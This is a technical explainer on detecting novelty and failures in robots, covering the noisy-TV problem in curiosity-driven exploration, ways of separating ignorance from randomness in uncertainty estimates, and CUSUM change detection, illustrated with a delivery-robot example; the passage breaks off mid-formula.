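A contrast set, a more modest stand-in, repeats a familiar task with a small change that leaves the goal the same, such as an extra object on the table or a reworded instruction. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) used contrast sets in *SAFECAST* with robots that follow written instructions. Their detector is a small network that predicts failure from the internal activity of the robot's control model. Unlike the detectors in the table, it learns from labelled failures. The team added contrast-set runs to both its training data and its calibration data.

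The added failed runs give the detector examples of more ways a task can go wrong. The successful ones add examples of harmless clutter and unfamiliar wording, and the threshold, which is calibrated only on successful runs, can rise to allow for these. That should reduce nuisance alarms, but a higher threshold may also miss dangers that produce similar scores.

Contrast sets increased the area under the ROC curve in all four settings, two simulated and two real. Their practical value was less clear in the real settings, which used the same robot arm with different control models, π0 and π0-FAST. With π0, contrast sets raised the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, from 0.41 to 0.54, but flagging every run would have scored 0.73 because more than half of the runs failed. With π0-FAST, they raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging every run.

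Rajaprakash and colleagues tested the detector on some changes beyond simple clutter, including new tasks and altered starting positions. They acknowledge that it may still perform worse on changes unlike those in the contrast sets. The extra runs also don't restore the conformal guarantee, because the team chose the changes, and a robot in use may not encounter the same ones in the same proportions.

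## Why random states keep looking new

Some false alarms persist even after you collect more normal runs. Suppose the delivery robot passes a fountain on every shift. The spray looks different in every image, so a detector that scores errors in predicting the next image may still flag the fountain after hundreds of visits. This is the noisy-TV problem, which researchers first encountered when they rewarded agents for finding surprises.

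### Curious agents and televisions

An agent that earns a point only at the end of a maze may never get there by chance, and then it has no reward to learn from. One remedy is a curiosity bonus. The agent trains a model to predict what it will observe next, and it gets a larger bonus when the prediction is worse. As the model improves in one part of the maze, the bonus there shrinks, and the agent earns more by going elsewhere.

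Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) describes a flaw in his earlier proposal to reward an agent for prediction error. If part of the environment is random, the errors there never shrink, so the agent keeps collecting the bonus without learning anything. He suggested rewarding improvement in the predictions instead. In a test world of 100 states with partly random reactions, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster with this reward than with random exploration. Schmidhuber's *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) illustrates the problem with an agent sitting in front of a screen of white noise.

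In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested how a television affected an agent exploring a nine-room maze. The agent saw images of the maze and could move forwards, turn left or right, or do nothing. It earned one point for reaching the farthest room, plus a bonus for errors in predicting features of the next image. It never found the goal without the bonus, but usually learned to reach it every time when the bonus was included. The team then added the television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Each change brought a picture the model couldn't predict, so the agent could earn bonuses indefinitely without exploring. Learning slowed drastically, although the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently in some long runs. The team had not seen this problem in the video games they tested, so they built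 the maze to demonstrate it.

The agent in that maze controlled the noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) separates noise that is already present from noise the agent can switch on. In one version of the paper's maze, a wall showed random pixels at every step. In another, choosing to stand idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The established methods lost more coverage in the second version, perhaps because the agent could produce the noise anywhere without having to find the wall.

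A test with a simulated car shows how much an agent's control over the noise can matter. The test gave the agent an extra action that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. One curiosity method predicts only features that help to identify the agent's own actions, so it should ignore noise that the agent doesn't cause. The agent caused this noise, and the share of the state space that it visited fell from 91% without the extra action to 13% with it. With a bonus for improvement in prediction, close to Schmidhuber's proposal, the share fell from 77% to 67%.

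An ordinary action can also keep changing what the agent sees, as a remote control does. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) compares the channel-changing action with a fire button in another maze. The paper's method measures novelty by the number of steps between observations. The view after a shot is one step from the view before it, so firing earns no bonus.

### Random pictures with fixed answers

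Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

- The model has seen too few similar examples (epistemic uncertainty).
- The outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty).
- The model lacks necessary information or is too simple.
- Training has failed to find the best version of the model.

Only the first reason indicates novelty. The third can make a predictable event look random. A pedestrian light may follow a strict timer, but a robot that can't observe the timer can't predict when the light will change.

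Random network distillation is meant to remove the second and third reasons. It uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random settings and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers from the observations the agent has collected, and its error serves as the novelty score. The first network always gives the same numbers for the same observation, however random the world is, and the second network is capable of representing them.

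The images can still be random, though. Each frame of television static is an input the second network has never seen, so the network's error falls only as far as it generalises from earlier frames. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a four-room maze. In one room, an extra reading took a new random value at every step, which raised the number of distinct states from 121 to 371. An agent using random network distillation visited 91% of these states, compared with 36% for an agent steered towards states whose learned representation resembles the goal's. The lower figure is better because most of the added states differ only in the random reading.

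The first agent also spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as the second, even after it had found the goal. The noise cut the first agent's success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the second agent, so the main harm was wasted time.

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that seems to avoid the trap. It learns which states tend to follow which, and gives the agent a bonus where the future is hard to predict from those patterns. Static that changes randomly at every step carries no information about later states, so recording it doesn't help the method match states with their futures. In a 256-by-256 grid with a noisy region, the agent covered every cell. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the team compared coverage only with the maximum possible, not with another method's. An agent can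 also cover the whole grid and still spend too long in the noisy part.

### Surprise is entropy plus divergence

Surprise is the negative log-probability that a model gave to what the agent then observed. Let q(x) be the true probability of observation x in some situation, and p(x) the model's. The average surprise is the average of −log p(x) over observations drawn from q. Adding and subtracting log q(x) splits it in two:

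E[−log p(x)] = E[−log q(x)] + E[log(q(x)/p(x))] = H(q) + D(q‖p).

H(q) is the entropy, which measures how random the observations are. D(q‖p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model's probabilities are correct and positive otherwise. Training can reduce only the divergence. With a perfect model, average surprise equals the entropy, no matter how often the agent has visited the state.

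Coins and dice make the difference concrete. The table uses logarithms to base 2, so surprise is in bits.

| What the agent observes | What the model expects | Entropy | Divergence | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fair die | fair die | 2.58 | 0 | 2.58 |
| Familiar fair coin | fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New two-headed coin | fair coin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Familiar coin, 90% heads | 90% heads | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
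| New two-headed coin | 90% heads | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The familiar die is more surprising than either two-headed coin, even though the agent fully understands the die and the two-headed coins are new. A threshold low enough to flag the coins would also flag every roll of the die. When a two-headed coin replaces a fair one, each flip scores exactly 1 bit before and after the swap, so no threshold on single flips can detect the change. When a two-headed coin replaces the biased coin, the average score falls.

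Many detectors use squared prediction error, which has the same structure. Its average is the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean. PEDM draws many predictions and keeps the smallest error, which partly protects it against noise it has learned. One of its draws will probably match a die roll, but none is likely to come close to matching thousands of independently flickering pixels.

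### Why simple images can look familiar

The last row of the table shows, on a small scale, the result mentioned in the previous section, in which models gave unfamiliar data a higher probability than their own training data. Nalisnick and co-workers reported it in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). Their models were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. According to Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, the AUROC in such tests can drop below 10%, far worse than guessing.

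*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) explains this with the identity above. House numbers are simpler than photographs of varied objects and presumably have lower entropy. If their entropy is lower by more than the divergence adds, average surprise is lower for the unfamiliar set. This also fits the findings that the effect occurs only when the new data is simpler than the training data, and that images of a single flat colour receive very high likelihoods.

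Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise only to the images of house numbers. As they increased the noise, AUROC rose from very low values to almost 1. The test supports the explanation but doesn't isolate entropy, because noisy house numbers are probably also further from anything in the training set. This method can't work as a detector by itself, because it requires knowing in advance which images are unfamiliar. Their practical version adds more noise to images that look less like the training set, according to a separate image-recognition network. It worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the model only the noise, so the separate network was supplying most of the information about novelty.

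Entropy may not be the whole explanation. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure it, because estimating it for images is difficult. They also concede that poor model fit, which other researchers blame, seems to play some part. If house numbers could never occur in the training distribution, a perfect model would give them zero probability and so infinite surprise, but the actual models did not.

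One of two common repairs is the typicality test, which flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed it in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), where it detected several of the difficult datasets. Over a long series of flips, it would also detect the two-headed coin that replaced the biased one, because 0.15 bits per flip is well below the usual 0.47. It would miss the two-headed coin that replaced the fair one, because that coin's surprise is exactly typical. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem warn of such cases, where entropy and divergence both change but their sum does not.

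The other repair subtracts the surprise under a second, more general model r:

[H(q) + D(q‖p)] − [H(q) + D(q‖r)] = D(q‖p) − D(q‖r).

The subtraction cancels the entropy. Some researchers use a model trained on millions of unrelated images for r, and others use the size of the image as a compressed PNG file. An image of a fountain compresses poorly, so the method subtracts a large amount. How well this works depends on r, because if r predicts an unfamiliar scene as badly as p does, the two divergences cancel too.

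### From exploring agents to fixed detectors

An exploring agent gets a bonus for surprise, so it learns to seek out noise and stay near it, which wastes exploration. The delivery robot gets no such bonus and meets noise only when its route passes some. Its detector then raises false alarms.

The exploring agent also keeps training its model, so anything learnable eventually stops earning a bonus. Engineers usually stop training a detector before they deploy it, so a new mural will keep setting off alarms, as the fountain does, until they retrain or recalibrate the detector. Adding images of the mural to the training data should stop the mural's alarms, but adding more images of the fountain will not stop the fountain's if the detector scores raw surprise.

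If the robot halts at each alarm and waits for the score to fall, it may still wait beside the fountain indefinitely. It needs a time limit on waiting, or a response that moves it away, such as backing up and taking another route.

### Four kinds of noise

The obvious correction is to compare each error with the normal error for that state. Schmidhuber's 1991 system already contained the main component, a "confidence module" that learned the expected prediction error for each input. He used this estimate to direct exploration, but a detector can use it to set its threshold.

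Suppose the robot predicts the brightness of one patch of the image, and its errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Subtracting the expected surprise from the actual surprise of an error e leaves

½(e²/σ² − 1),

using natural logarithms. This depends only on e/σ, so a threshold on the corrected surprise is the same as a threshold at a fixed number of standard deviations in each state. The calibration per time step described earlier works in a similar way, with the step number in place of the state.

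Let σ be 1 on open pavement and 10 beside the fountain. A single threshold of 4 flags 0.006% of steps on open pavement but 69% beside the fountain. Raising it to 40 everywhere would greatly reduce the flags beside the fountain, but the detector would then miss most dangers on the pavement. Setting the threshold at four standard deviations in each state makes it 4 on the pavement and 40 beside the fountain. The table compares these thresholds with the single threshold of 4 in four cases.

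| Case | Example | Steps flagged, single threshold | Steps flagged, threshold per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise seen in training | the fountain on a normal day | 69% | 0.006% |
| Noise new in kind | a flickering screen on open pavement, σ = 10 | 69% | 69% |
| Known noise, but stronger | the fountain in high wind, σ = 20 | 84% | 4.6% |
| Novelty inside noise | an obstacle behind the spray that shifts brightness by 15 | 89% | 0.6% |

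The correction cures the first case completely, provided the calibration runs include enough visits to the fountain to estimate σ.

It does not help with the flickering screen, because the robot still expects errors typical of open pavement and will probably raise a nuisance alarm. A confidence module might prevent this alarm by generalising from the fountain to anything that flickers, but that would be risky because a burning litter bin flickers too. The module has to extrapolate how large an error is normal for unfamiliar inputs. Avoiding this requires methods that directly estimate the model's uncertainty due to limited training data.

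In high wind, the corrected detector flags 4.6% of steps, or about one every two seconds. Whether these flags are useful depends on the cause. Stronger spray needs no response, but if the extra noise comes from a failing camera, somebody should know.

The obstacle behind the spray is the most serious case. A shift of 15 would set off the alarm at every step on open pavement, but it is only 1.5 standard deviations beside the fountain. If the robot takes five seconds to pass and the errors are independent, the corrected detector has about a 27% chance of flagging the obstacle at least once.

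The single threshold flags 89% of steps with the obstacle but also 69% of steps without it, so an alarm is very weak evidence of an obstacle. Still, a robot that stopped at every alarm would have been protected by accident. The correction removes this protection along with the false alarms, and engineers who test it only on normal runs will see the drop in false alarms but not the lost protection. If the obstacle stays in view, averaging the error over 25 steps would reduce the noise to a standard deviation of 2 and make the shift easy to detect, but this would take two and a half seconds.

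With the correction, the detector can also miss a fault that makes its readings more predictable. Suppose the camera freezes while the robot waits beside the fountain. The brightness error stays at whatever it was at that moment, almost certainly below 40, so each reading looks normal even though the readings no longer vary. A separate check for identical readings would catch the fault within a second or so.

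Faults in the calibration data cause similar trouble. If a loose cable made the image flicker on one stretch of road during the calibration runs, the detector will treat flicker there as normal.

Some places are dangerous because they are random. On wet cobbles, for example, the robot may skid unpredictably even after months of practice. An uncorrected detector would raise many alarms there, and the corrected one would raise few. The extra alarms count as false, but if the robot slowed down because of them, its engineers need to set a speed limit for wet cobbles before they apply the correction.

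## Telling ignorance from randomness, and how far it can be done

A detector that allows for the usual noise in each state may still treat something new, such as a burning bin, as something merely random, such as a fountain. A better score would rise with the model's ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) but not with randomness in the world (aleatoric uncertainty). Several methods aim to produce such a score, but researchers disagree about whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated at all.

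### Entropy and disagreement

Suppose the delivery robot crosses a canal by a lifting bridge that it can't see until it is close. Two models, trained on the same runs from different random starting points, each predict the probability that the bridge will be up. Such a group of models is an ensemble. The entropy of their average prediction measures the total uncertainty, which splits into two parts:

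H(p̄) = average of H(pᵢ) + disagreement,

where pᵢ is the prediction of model i and p̄ is the average prediction. The average entropy is how uncertain the models are individually, and the disagreement is whatever remains. It equals the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model, or how much the outcome would tell, on average, about which model to believe.

| Model 1: bridge up | Model 2: bridge up | Average | Total (bits) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
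|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

In the first row, every model gives the bridge even odds, so the whole bit counts as randomness. In the second, each model gives one outcome a probability of 0.9, for an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits. But the models favor different outcomes, so the other 0.53 bits count as ignorance.

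For readings such as brightness, the total variance is likewise the sum of two parts, the average of the predicted variances and the variance of the predicted means. If two models predict 40 and 60, each with a variance of 25, the total variance is 25 + 100 = 125.

The split gives odd results when the models are confident. Suppose one of two models is certain that the bridge is down and the other gives a 10% chance that it is up. The total uncertainty is 0.29 bits, and the formula counts 82% of it as randomness. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with only two possible outcomes, no pair of models with that total can show more disagreement. A larger ensemble can. If 19 models are certain that the bridge is down and a twentieth is certain that it is up, the total is the same and all of it is disagreement.

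Christensen and colleagues also trained ensembles of image classifiers, holding back three classes from training to use as novelties. As the networks grew larger and more confident, disagreement between ensemble members shrank to about a fifth of the total uncertainty. The average entropy, which is supposed to measure randomness, often detected the new classes better than disagreement did.

### Scores borrowed from exploring agents

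Agents that explore out of curiosity also need to tell ignorance from randomness, or they linger in front of unpredictable images, such as those on a television. A novelty detector could use these agents' scores, but some of the scores require information that a robot doesn't have when it must decide. In the table, s is the state, a is the action, s′ is the next state and f is a model that predicts s′.

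| Method | Score | What the robot needs at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | variance of fᵢ(s, a) across the models | the state and a proposed action |
| Random network distillation | ‖h(s) − ĥ(s)‖², where ĥ imitates a fixed random network h | the state |
| Noise subtraction | ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖² − λΣ(s, a), where Σ is the predicted noise variance | the next state |
| Learning progress | expected error before the latest training update − error after it | the next state and further training |
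| Curiosity-Critic | error − φ(s, a), where φ predicts the error that training can't remove | the next state |

**Ensemble disagreement** is the only one of the five that can warn about a particular action before the robot takes it. Beside the fountain, models with enough training should all predict the same average image, so they disagree little even though their errors are large. In the simulated car test described earlier, Hou and colleagues found that an agent driven by disagreement visited 91% of the state space without the noise-producing action and 61% with it.

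The size of the spread depends partly on how the models are trained. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows this for linear models with more weights than training examples. If the random initial weights have scale α, the variance across the ensemble at a new input is proportional to α², so doubling α quadruples the apparent ignorance. A threshold calibrated on the same ensemble could account for this, but the score is not an absolute measure of ignorance.

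Random network distillation is also easy to deploy because it needs only the current state. Like other detectors that score only the state, it could miss black ice, which looks like ordinary road.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker et al., 2021) proposes **noise subtraction**, which subtracts the predicted noise variance, multiplied by a weight λ, from the squared prediction error. If λ is 1 and the predicted variance is correct, the noise cancels on average and only the model's own error remains. This suits an exploring agent because it adds up its bonus over thousands of steps.

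Subtracting the noise variance helps less when a detector judges single steps. In the fountain example, errors had a standard deviation of 1 on open pavement and 10 beside the fountain, and a single threshold of 4 flagged 69% of steps beside the fountain. Squaring that threshold and subtracting the pavement's variance gives an equivalent threshold of 16 − 1 = 15. Beside the fountain, where the variance is 100, the detector then raises an alarm when the squared error exceeds 115, which happens on 28% of steps. Dividing each error by its standard deviation, as in the previous section, cut the rate to 0.006%. A detector should therefore either divide errors this way or average the subtracted score over many steps.

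**Learning progress** is how Hou and colleagues carry out Schmidhuber's proposal to reward improvement in the predictions. Their score is

g(s, a) − log(mean squared error of the current model),

where g is a second network's estimate of the same logarithm for the model before its latest update. The second network is there because a comparison of two single errors would itself be noisy.

One experiment compared learning progress with noise subtraction on pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to the same picture, and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. With learning progress, the bonuses for both transitions reached zero after about 150 training steps. With noise subtraction, they took about 400 steps, and until then an agent would have favoured the random transition.

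In the maze from the previous section, the learning-progress agent visited an average of 1,434 of the 2,176 reachable positions with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the random photographs, more than any other method tested in each case. Without noise, a method that compares new observations with remembered ones did slightly better than learning progress. In the car test with noise, learning progress covered slightly more of the state space than disagreement did, but results varied too much across the five runs per method to be confident in that difference.

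A deployed detector can rarely use learning progress. To find out whether a flooded underpass is learnable, the robot would have to drive into the water, collect transitions there and retrain on them. With enough time and computing power, it could safely watch a mural or a fountain from a distance and see whether its errors fell. Engineers could also retrain on the flagged recordings after a shift. Recordings whose errors fell would point to something new, and the rest would probably be noise. That would help the engineers recalibrate the detector, but the robot would already have had to decide what to do.

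Instead of waiting to see how far the error falls, *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the error that will remain on each transition once the model has finished learning. That final error isn't known in advance, so the critic trains on the model's error just after each update.

They tested it on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In one half, every cell had a fixed picture, and in the other half the pixels were random on each visit. The agent started on the random side and took 35,000 steps, and then they measured how well its model predicted the fixed pictures. Each figure below is an average over five runs.

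| What the agent sought | Final error on fixed pictures |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Improvement after one update | 2.94 |
| Random network distillation on the picture | 6.84 |
| Random network distillation on the cell's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic given the true noise level | 1.74 |

The critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400, long before the model had learned the fixed pictures. It is easier to learn how unpredictable a cell is than to learn what it shows. The two results for random network distillation depended heavily on the input. The method handled the noise fairly well when it received only the cell's position, because the position contained no noise.

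The comparison used one small grid and left out ensembles. Random movement was also a strong baseline, because without obstacles an agent moving at random reaches the learnable half anyway.

A detector could use a trained critic's score at once, without further learning. But the critic's estimates were good in the grid partly because exploration corrected its mistakes. If the critic underestimated the noise in a cell, the agent kept returning there, which gave the critic more examples. A robot with a frozen critic gets no such correction. In an unfamiliar state, an estimate that is too low causes a false alarm, which people may notice, but one that is too high can hide a danger.

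### The case against a clean split

Part of the dispute is about how to define ignorance. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) considers a learner whose data leave only two possible models, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". The learner's ignorance is at its maximum if measured by how much the models disagree, but close to its minimum if measured by how many models remain possible, because the data have ruled out all the others. Some researchers instead measure ignorance by distance from the training data, so the answer depends on where those data lie.

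Estimates of ignorance and noise also tend to rise and fall together. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a benchmark by Mucsányi and co-workers in which the two had a rank correlation of 0.8 to 0.999 across a wide range of methods. Noise estimates detected unfamiliar images about as well as ignorance estimates did.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that correlation alone proves little, because unfamiliar images may also be ambiguous ones. They changed one source of uncertainty at a time. To vary ignorance, they trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should leave the noise estimate unchanged. To vary randomness, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should leave the estimate of ignorance roughly unchanged.

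No method passed both tests consistently. The best result for ignorance came from an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The disagreement among its networks closely followed the amount of training data and had almost no correlation (0.015) with the accuracy lost to shuffled labels. Its noise estimate failed, because it had a correlation of 0.95 with the accuracy lost to having less data. When the team instead fine-tuned networks already trained on ImageNet, each estimate had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the source it was supposed to ignore. Engineers who build a robot's vision on a ready-made network should therefore run such tests on their own system.

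### When ignorance counts as noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, explain one way in which ignorance ends up in the noise estimate. A model that learns a variance from its own errors can't tell whether an error came from chance or from its own bias. If the true average is f, the model's prediction is f̂ and the true noise variance is σ², the variance it learns is about

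σ² + (f − f̂)².

They trained an ensemble on a curve that wiggled sharply on the left, with almost no noise, and was smooth but noisy on the right. The networks smoothed over the wiggles. On the left, they predicted much more noise than there was, and they disagreed little because they all made the same mistake. The networks also shared one training set, so their spread reflected only random differences in training. When the team trained 200 networks on 20 separate datasets, the predictions varied more than the ensemble's spread had indicated.

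Mistaking ignorance for noise is the more dangerous error for a detector, because it raises the threshold exactly where the model is wrong. The opposite error causes needless stops. Suppose the robot's model always predicts a speed on one ramp that is 3 centimetres per second too low, and the true noise has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per second. The learned variance is 1 + 9 = 10, so a threshold of four standard deviations is 12.6 centimetres per second instead of 4. If a failing brake then adds 8 centimetres per second to the speed, the error is about 11, and the detector flags only about 5% of steps, whereas with an unbiased model it would flag nearly all of them.

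Engineers can find this fault in normal runs, because the errors on the ramp average 3 rather than zero. Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately on held-out data and treating any estimate of ignorance as a lower bound. Neither precaution reveals how biased the model is in places the robot has never been. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that Curiosity-Critic has the same weakness, because its noise level includes any error the model cannot learn to remove. This helps an exploring agent avoid trying to learn what its model can't, but a detector would learn to accept those errors as normal.

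### Separate training, or a narrower aim

In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) accept much of the criticism. They cite a proof by Tomov and co-workers that different mixtures of ignorance and ambiguity can lead to the same best prediction, so no calculation on that prediction alone can tell the mixtures apart. They therefore train two separate outputs, one to estimate the size of the network's own errors and the other to estimate how much people disagreed about each example. Training either output does not affect the other.

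On five text datasets, the correlation between the estimates of ignorance and randomness was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods. Part of this drop occurred because the training penalised correlation. Without the penalty, the correlation on one dataset was 0.12 to 0.23. A stricter test is whether the estimate of ignorance still identifies errors on ambiguous questions. On the most ambiguous questions in one dataset, its AUROC was 0.65, while the standard methods scored 0.51 to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

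This approach requires examples labelled with their ambiguity. The robot's engineers could produce similar examples by driving through the same states many times and recording how much the outcomes varied. They can't do that for states nobody anticipated, so both outputs would be extrapolations there.

Kirchhof and colleagues suggest starting from the decision instead. They point to a method that first checks whether an input is far from the training data, then whether the classifier is unsure, and declines to answer if either is true. This doesn't require deciding which check measures ignorance. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) applies a similar standard, testing whether each estimate beats the other at its intended task.

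The delivery robot often has to decide whether to ask for help or look again. If the camera clearly shows a strange object, a remote operator may recognise it. If glare hides the path, the operator sees the same glare, so the robot should move the camera or wait. The scores for ignorance and ambiguity can overlap a good deal and still lead to the better choice most of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues tested how well the two could be separated on 500 questions. A standard method rated 79% of the questions as either low on both or high on both, leaving few cases where the scores would lead to different responses. Separate training spread the questions almost evenly over the four combinations of low and high. The network answered 83% of questions correctly when only ambiguity was high and 66% when only ignorance was high, so the distinction carried some information about when to seek help.

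### Random to whom?

The lifting bridge, like the pedestrian light whose timer the robot can't observe, is random only to those who lack information. Its keeper announces each lift by radio, but to a robot without a receiver, the lifts may still look random after a thousand crossings, and another thousand wouldn't change that.

Young reduces this problem to a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that determines the outcome in one place. All the training data come from elsewhere, where outcomes don't depend on the bit, so more of the same data can't reduce the uncertainty, but a single observation in the right place removes it. All of this uncertainty is ignorance by the mutual-information measure, but none of it is by the common definition, which includes only uncertainty that more training data would remove. Young concludes that the two definitions contradict each other, and that an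 estimate should distinguish a need for more data from a need for different data.

Ensembles don't help here. In a version where the outcome matched the hidden bit 90% of the time, the true ignorance was 0.53 bits. An ideal ensemble would have half its models predicting 90% and half predicting 10%, as in the second row of the bridge table. But training moved all eight of Young's networks towards 50%, as in the first row, because that is the best single prediction. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005 bits, while the true ignorance stayed the same.

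Kirchhof and colleagues describe a similar problem with chatbots. The uncertainty in an ambiguous question seems irreducible until the chatbot asks what the user meant. They cite an older argument by the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen that calling an uncertainty random partly means that nobody intends to reduce it.

A detector that discounts expected randomness would not raise an alarm as the robot approached the bridge, even though driving onto it while it was raised would be a disaster. The robot could find out whether the bridge was raised by stopping at the last corner for a few seconds to look. It can't work out from its models' predictions that looking would help, so its engineers have to know this and program the stop.

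## Detecting a change quickly without constant false alarms

Suppose novelty scores are independent and normally distributed, and a worn bearing raises the delivery robot's average score by one standard deviation from then on. Without the fault, scores are at least that far above average on about one step in six, so a single score at that level is weak evidence of a fault. To average one false alarm an hour, a detector that checks each score separately needs a threshold about four standard deviations above the normal average. With the worn bearing, a score exceeds that threshold about once in 820 steps, so the alarm takes 82 seconds on average. A detector that adds up the evidence from successive steps can raise the alarm in about two seconds without raising more false alarms.

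Both approaches come from factory quality control. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the first to Walter Shewhart, who plotted measurements on a chart and raised an alarm when one fell outside set limits. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead, a method called CUSUM, for cumulative sum.

### Page's running total

Let f₀ be the probability density of normal scores and f₁ their density after the change. If the change began at step k, the scores before k came from f₀ and the rest from f₁. If nothing changed, they all came from f₀. Dividing the first likelihood by the second cancels everything before k, and taking logarithms leaves

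log(f₁(xₖ)/f₀(xₖ)) + … + log(f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)).

Nobody knows k, so Page's method uses whichever start gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative. It doesn't need to try every start again at each step, because the best sum either extends the previous best or starts afresh:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ))).

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Before the change, the log-ratio is negative on average, so W keeps falling back to zero. After the change, it is positive on average, so W climbs.

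For normally distributed scores that rise by one standard deviation, the log-ratio is x − ½. In the invented example below, the change begins at step 6.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| x − 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
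| W | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

With a threshold of 4, the alarm comes at step 10. The method estimates that the change began at step 6, when W last rose from zero. A detector that tested each score separately would need a threshold of about 2.75 to have the same false-alarm rate, and none of these scores reaches it. But a threshold of 4 is too low for the robot because it would produce a false alarm about every 34 seconds.

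### Run length, delay and the best possible detector

The average run length is the mean time to the first false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay depends on when the change happens and on the scores just before it. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a detector by its worst case. If τ is the time of the alarm, the worst-case delay is the largest value of

E[(τ − n)⁺ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁]

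over every possible time n of the change and every possible set of earlier scores. (The plus sign means that a negative delay counts as zero.) For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that starts when W is zero, so engineers can measure it by simulating a change at the first step.

Lorden compared all detectors whose average run length is at least some value γ. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he showed that the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the smallest possible worst-case delay approaches 1 as γ grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure, not just in the limit. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) notes that his result applies to independent observations. The result also assumes that the change is abrupt and permanent and that the designer knows both distributions.

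Albert Shiryaev's version uses a prior probability for when the change begins, instead of assuming the worst case. If the change has not yet begun, it begins at the next step with a fixed probability ρ. Let p be the probability, given the scores so far, that the change has already begun. At each step, the detector first increases p to p + (1 − p)ρ, then multiplies the corresponding odds by f₁(x)/f₀(x). It raises an alarm when p is high enough. For any limit on the probability that the alarm is false, this rule has the shortest average delay. It suits a designer who knows the base rate, but ρ is hard to estimate for dangers nobody has seen.

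Letting ρ shrink to zero gives the Shiryaev-Roberts rule, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting times instead of keeping the largest, as CUSUM does. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains that this rule is optimal when judged by the average delay in detecting a change in the distant future. This measure is arguably closer to the robot's situation than Lorden's worst case, but the two rules usually perform similarly.

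### What fewer false alarms cost

When false alarms are rare, the delay of the best detectors is roughly

delay ≈ log(average run length) / D(f₁‖f₀),

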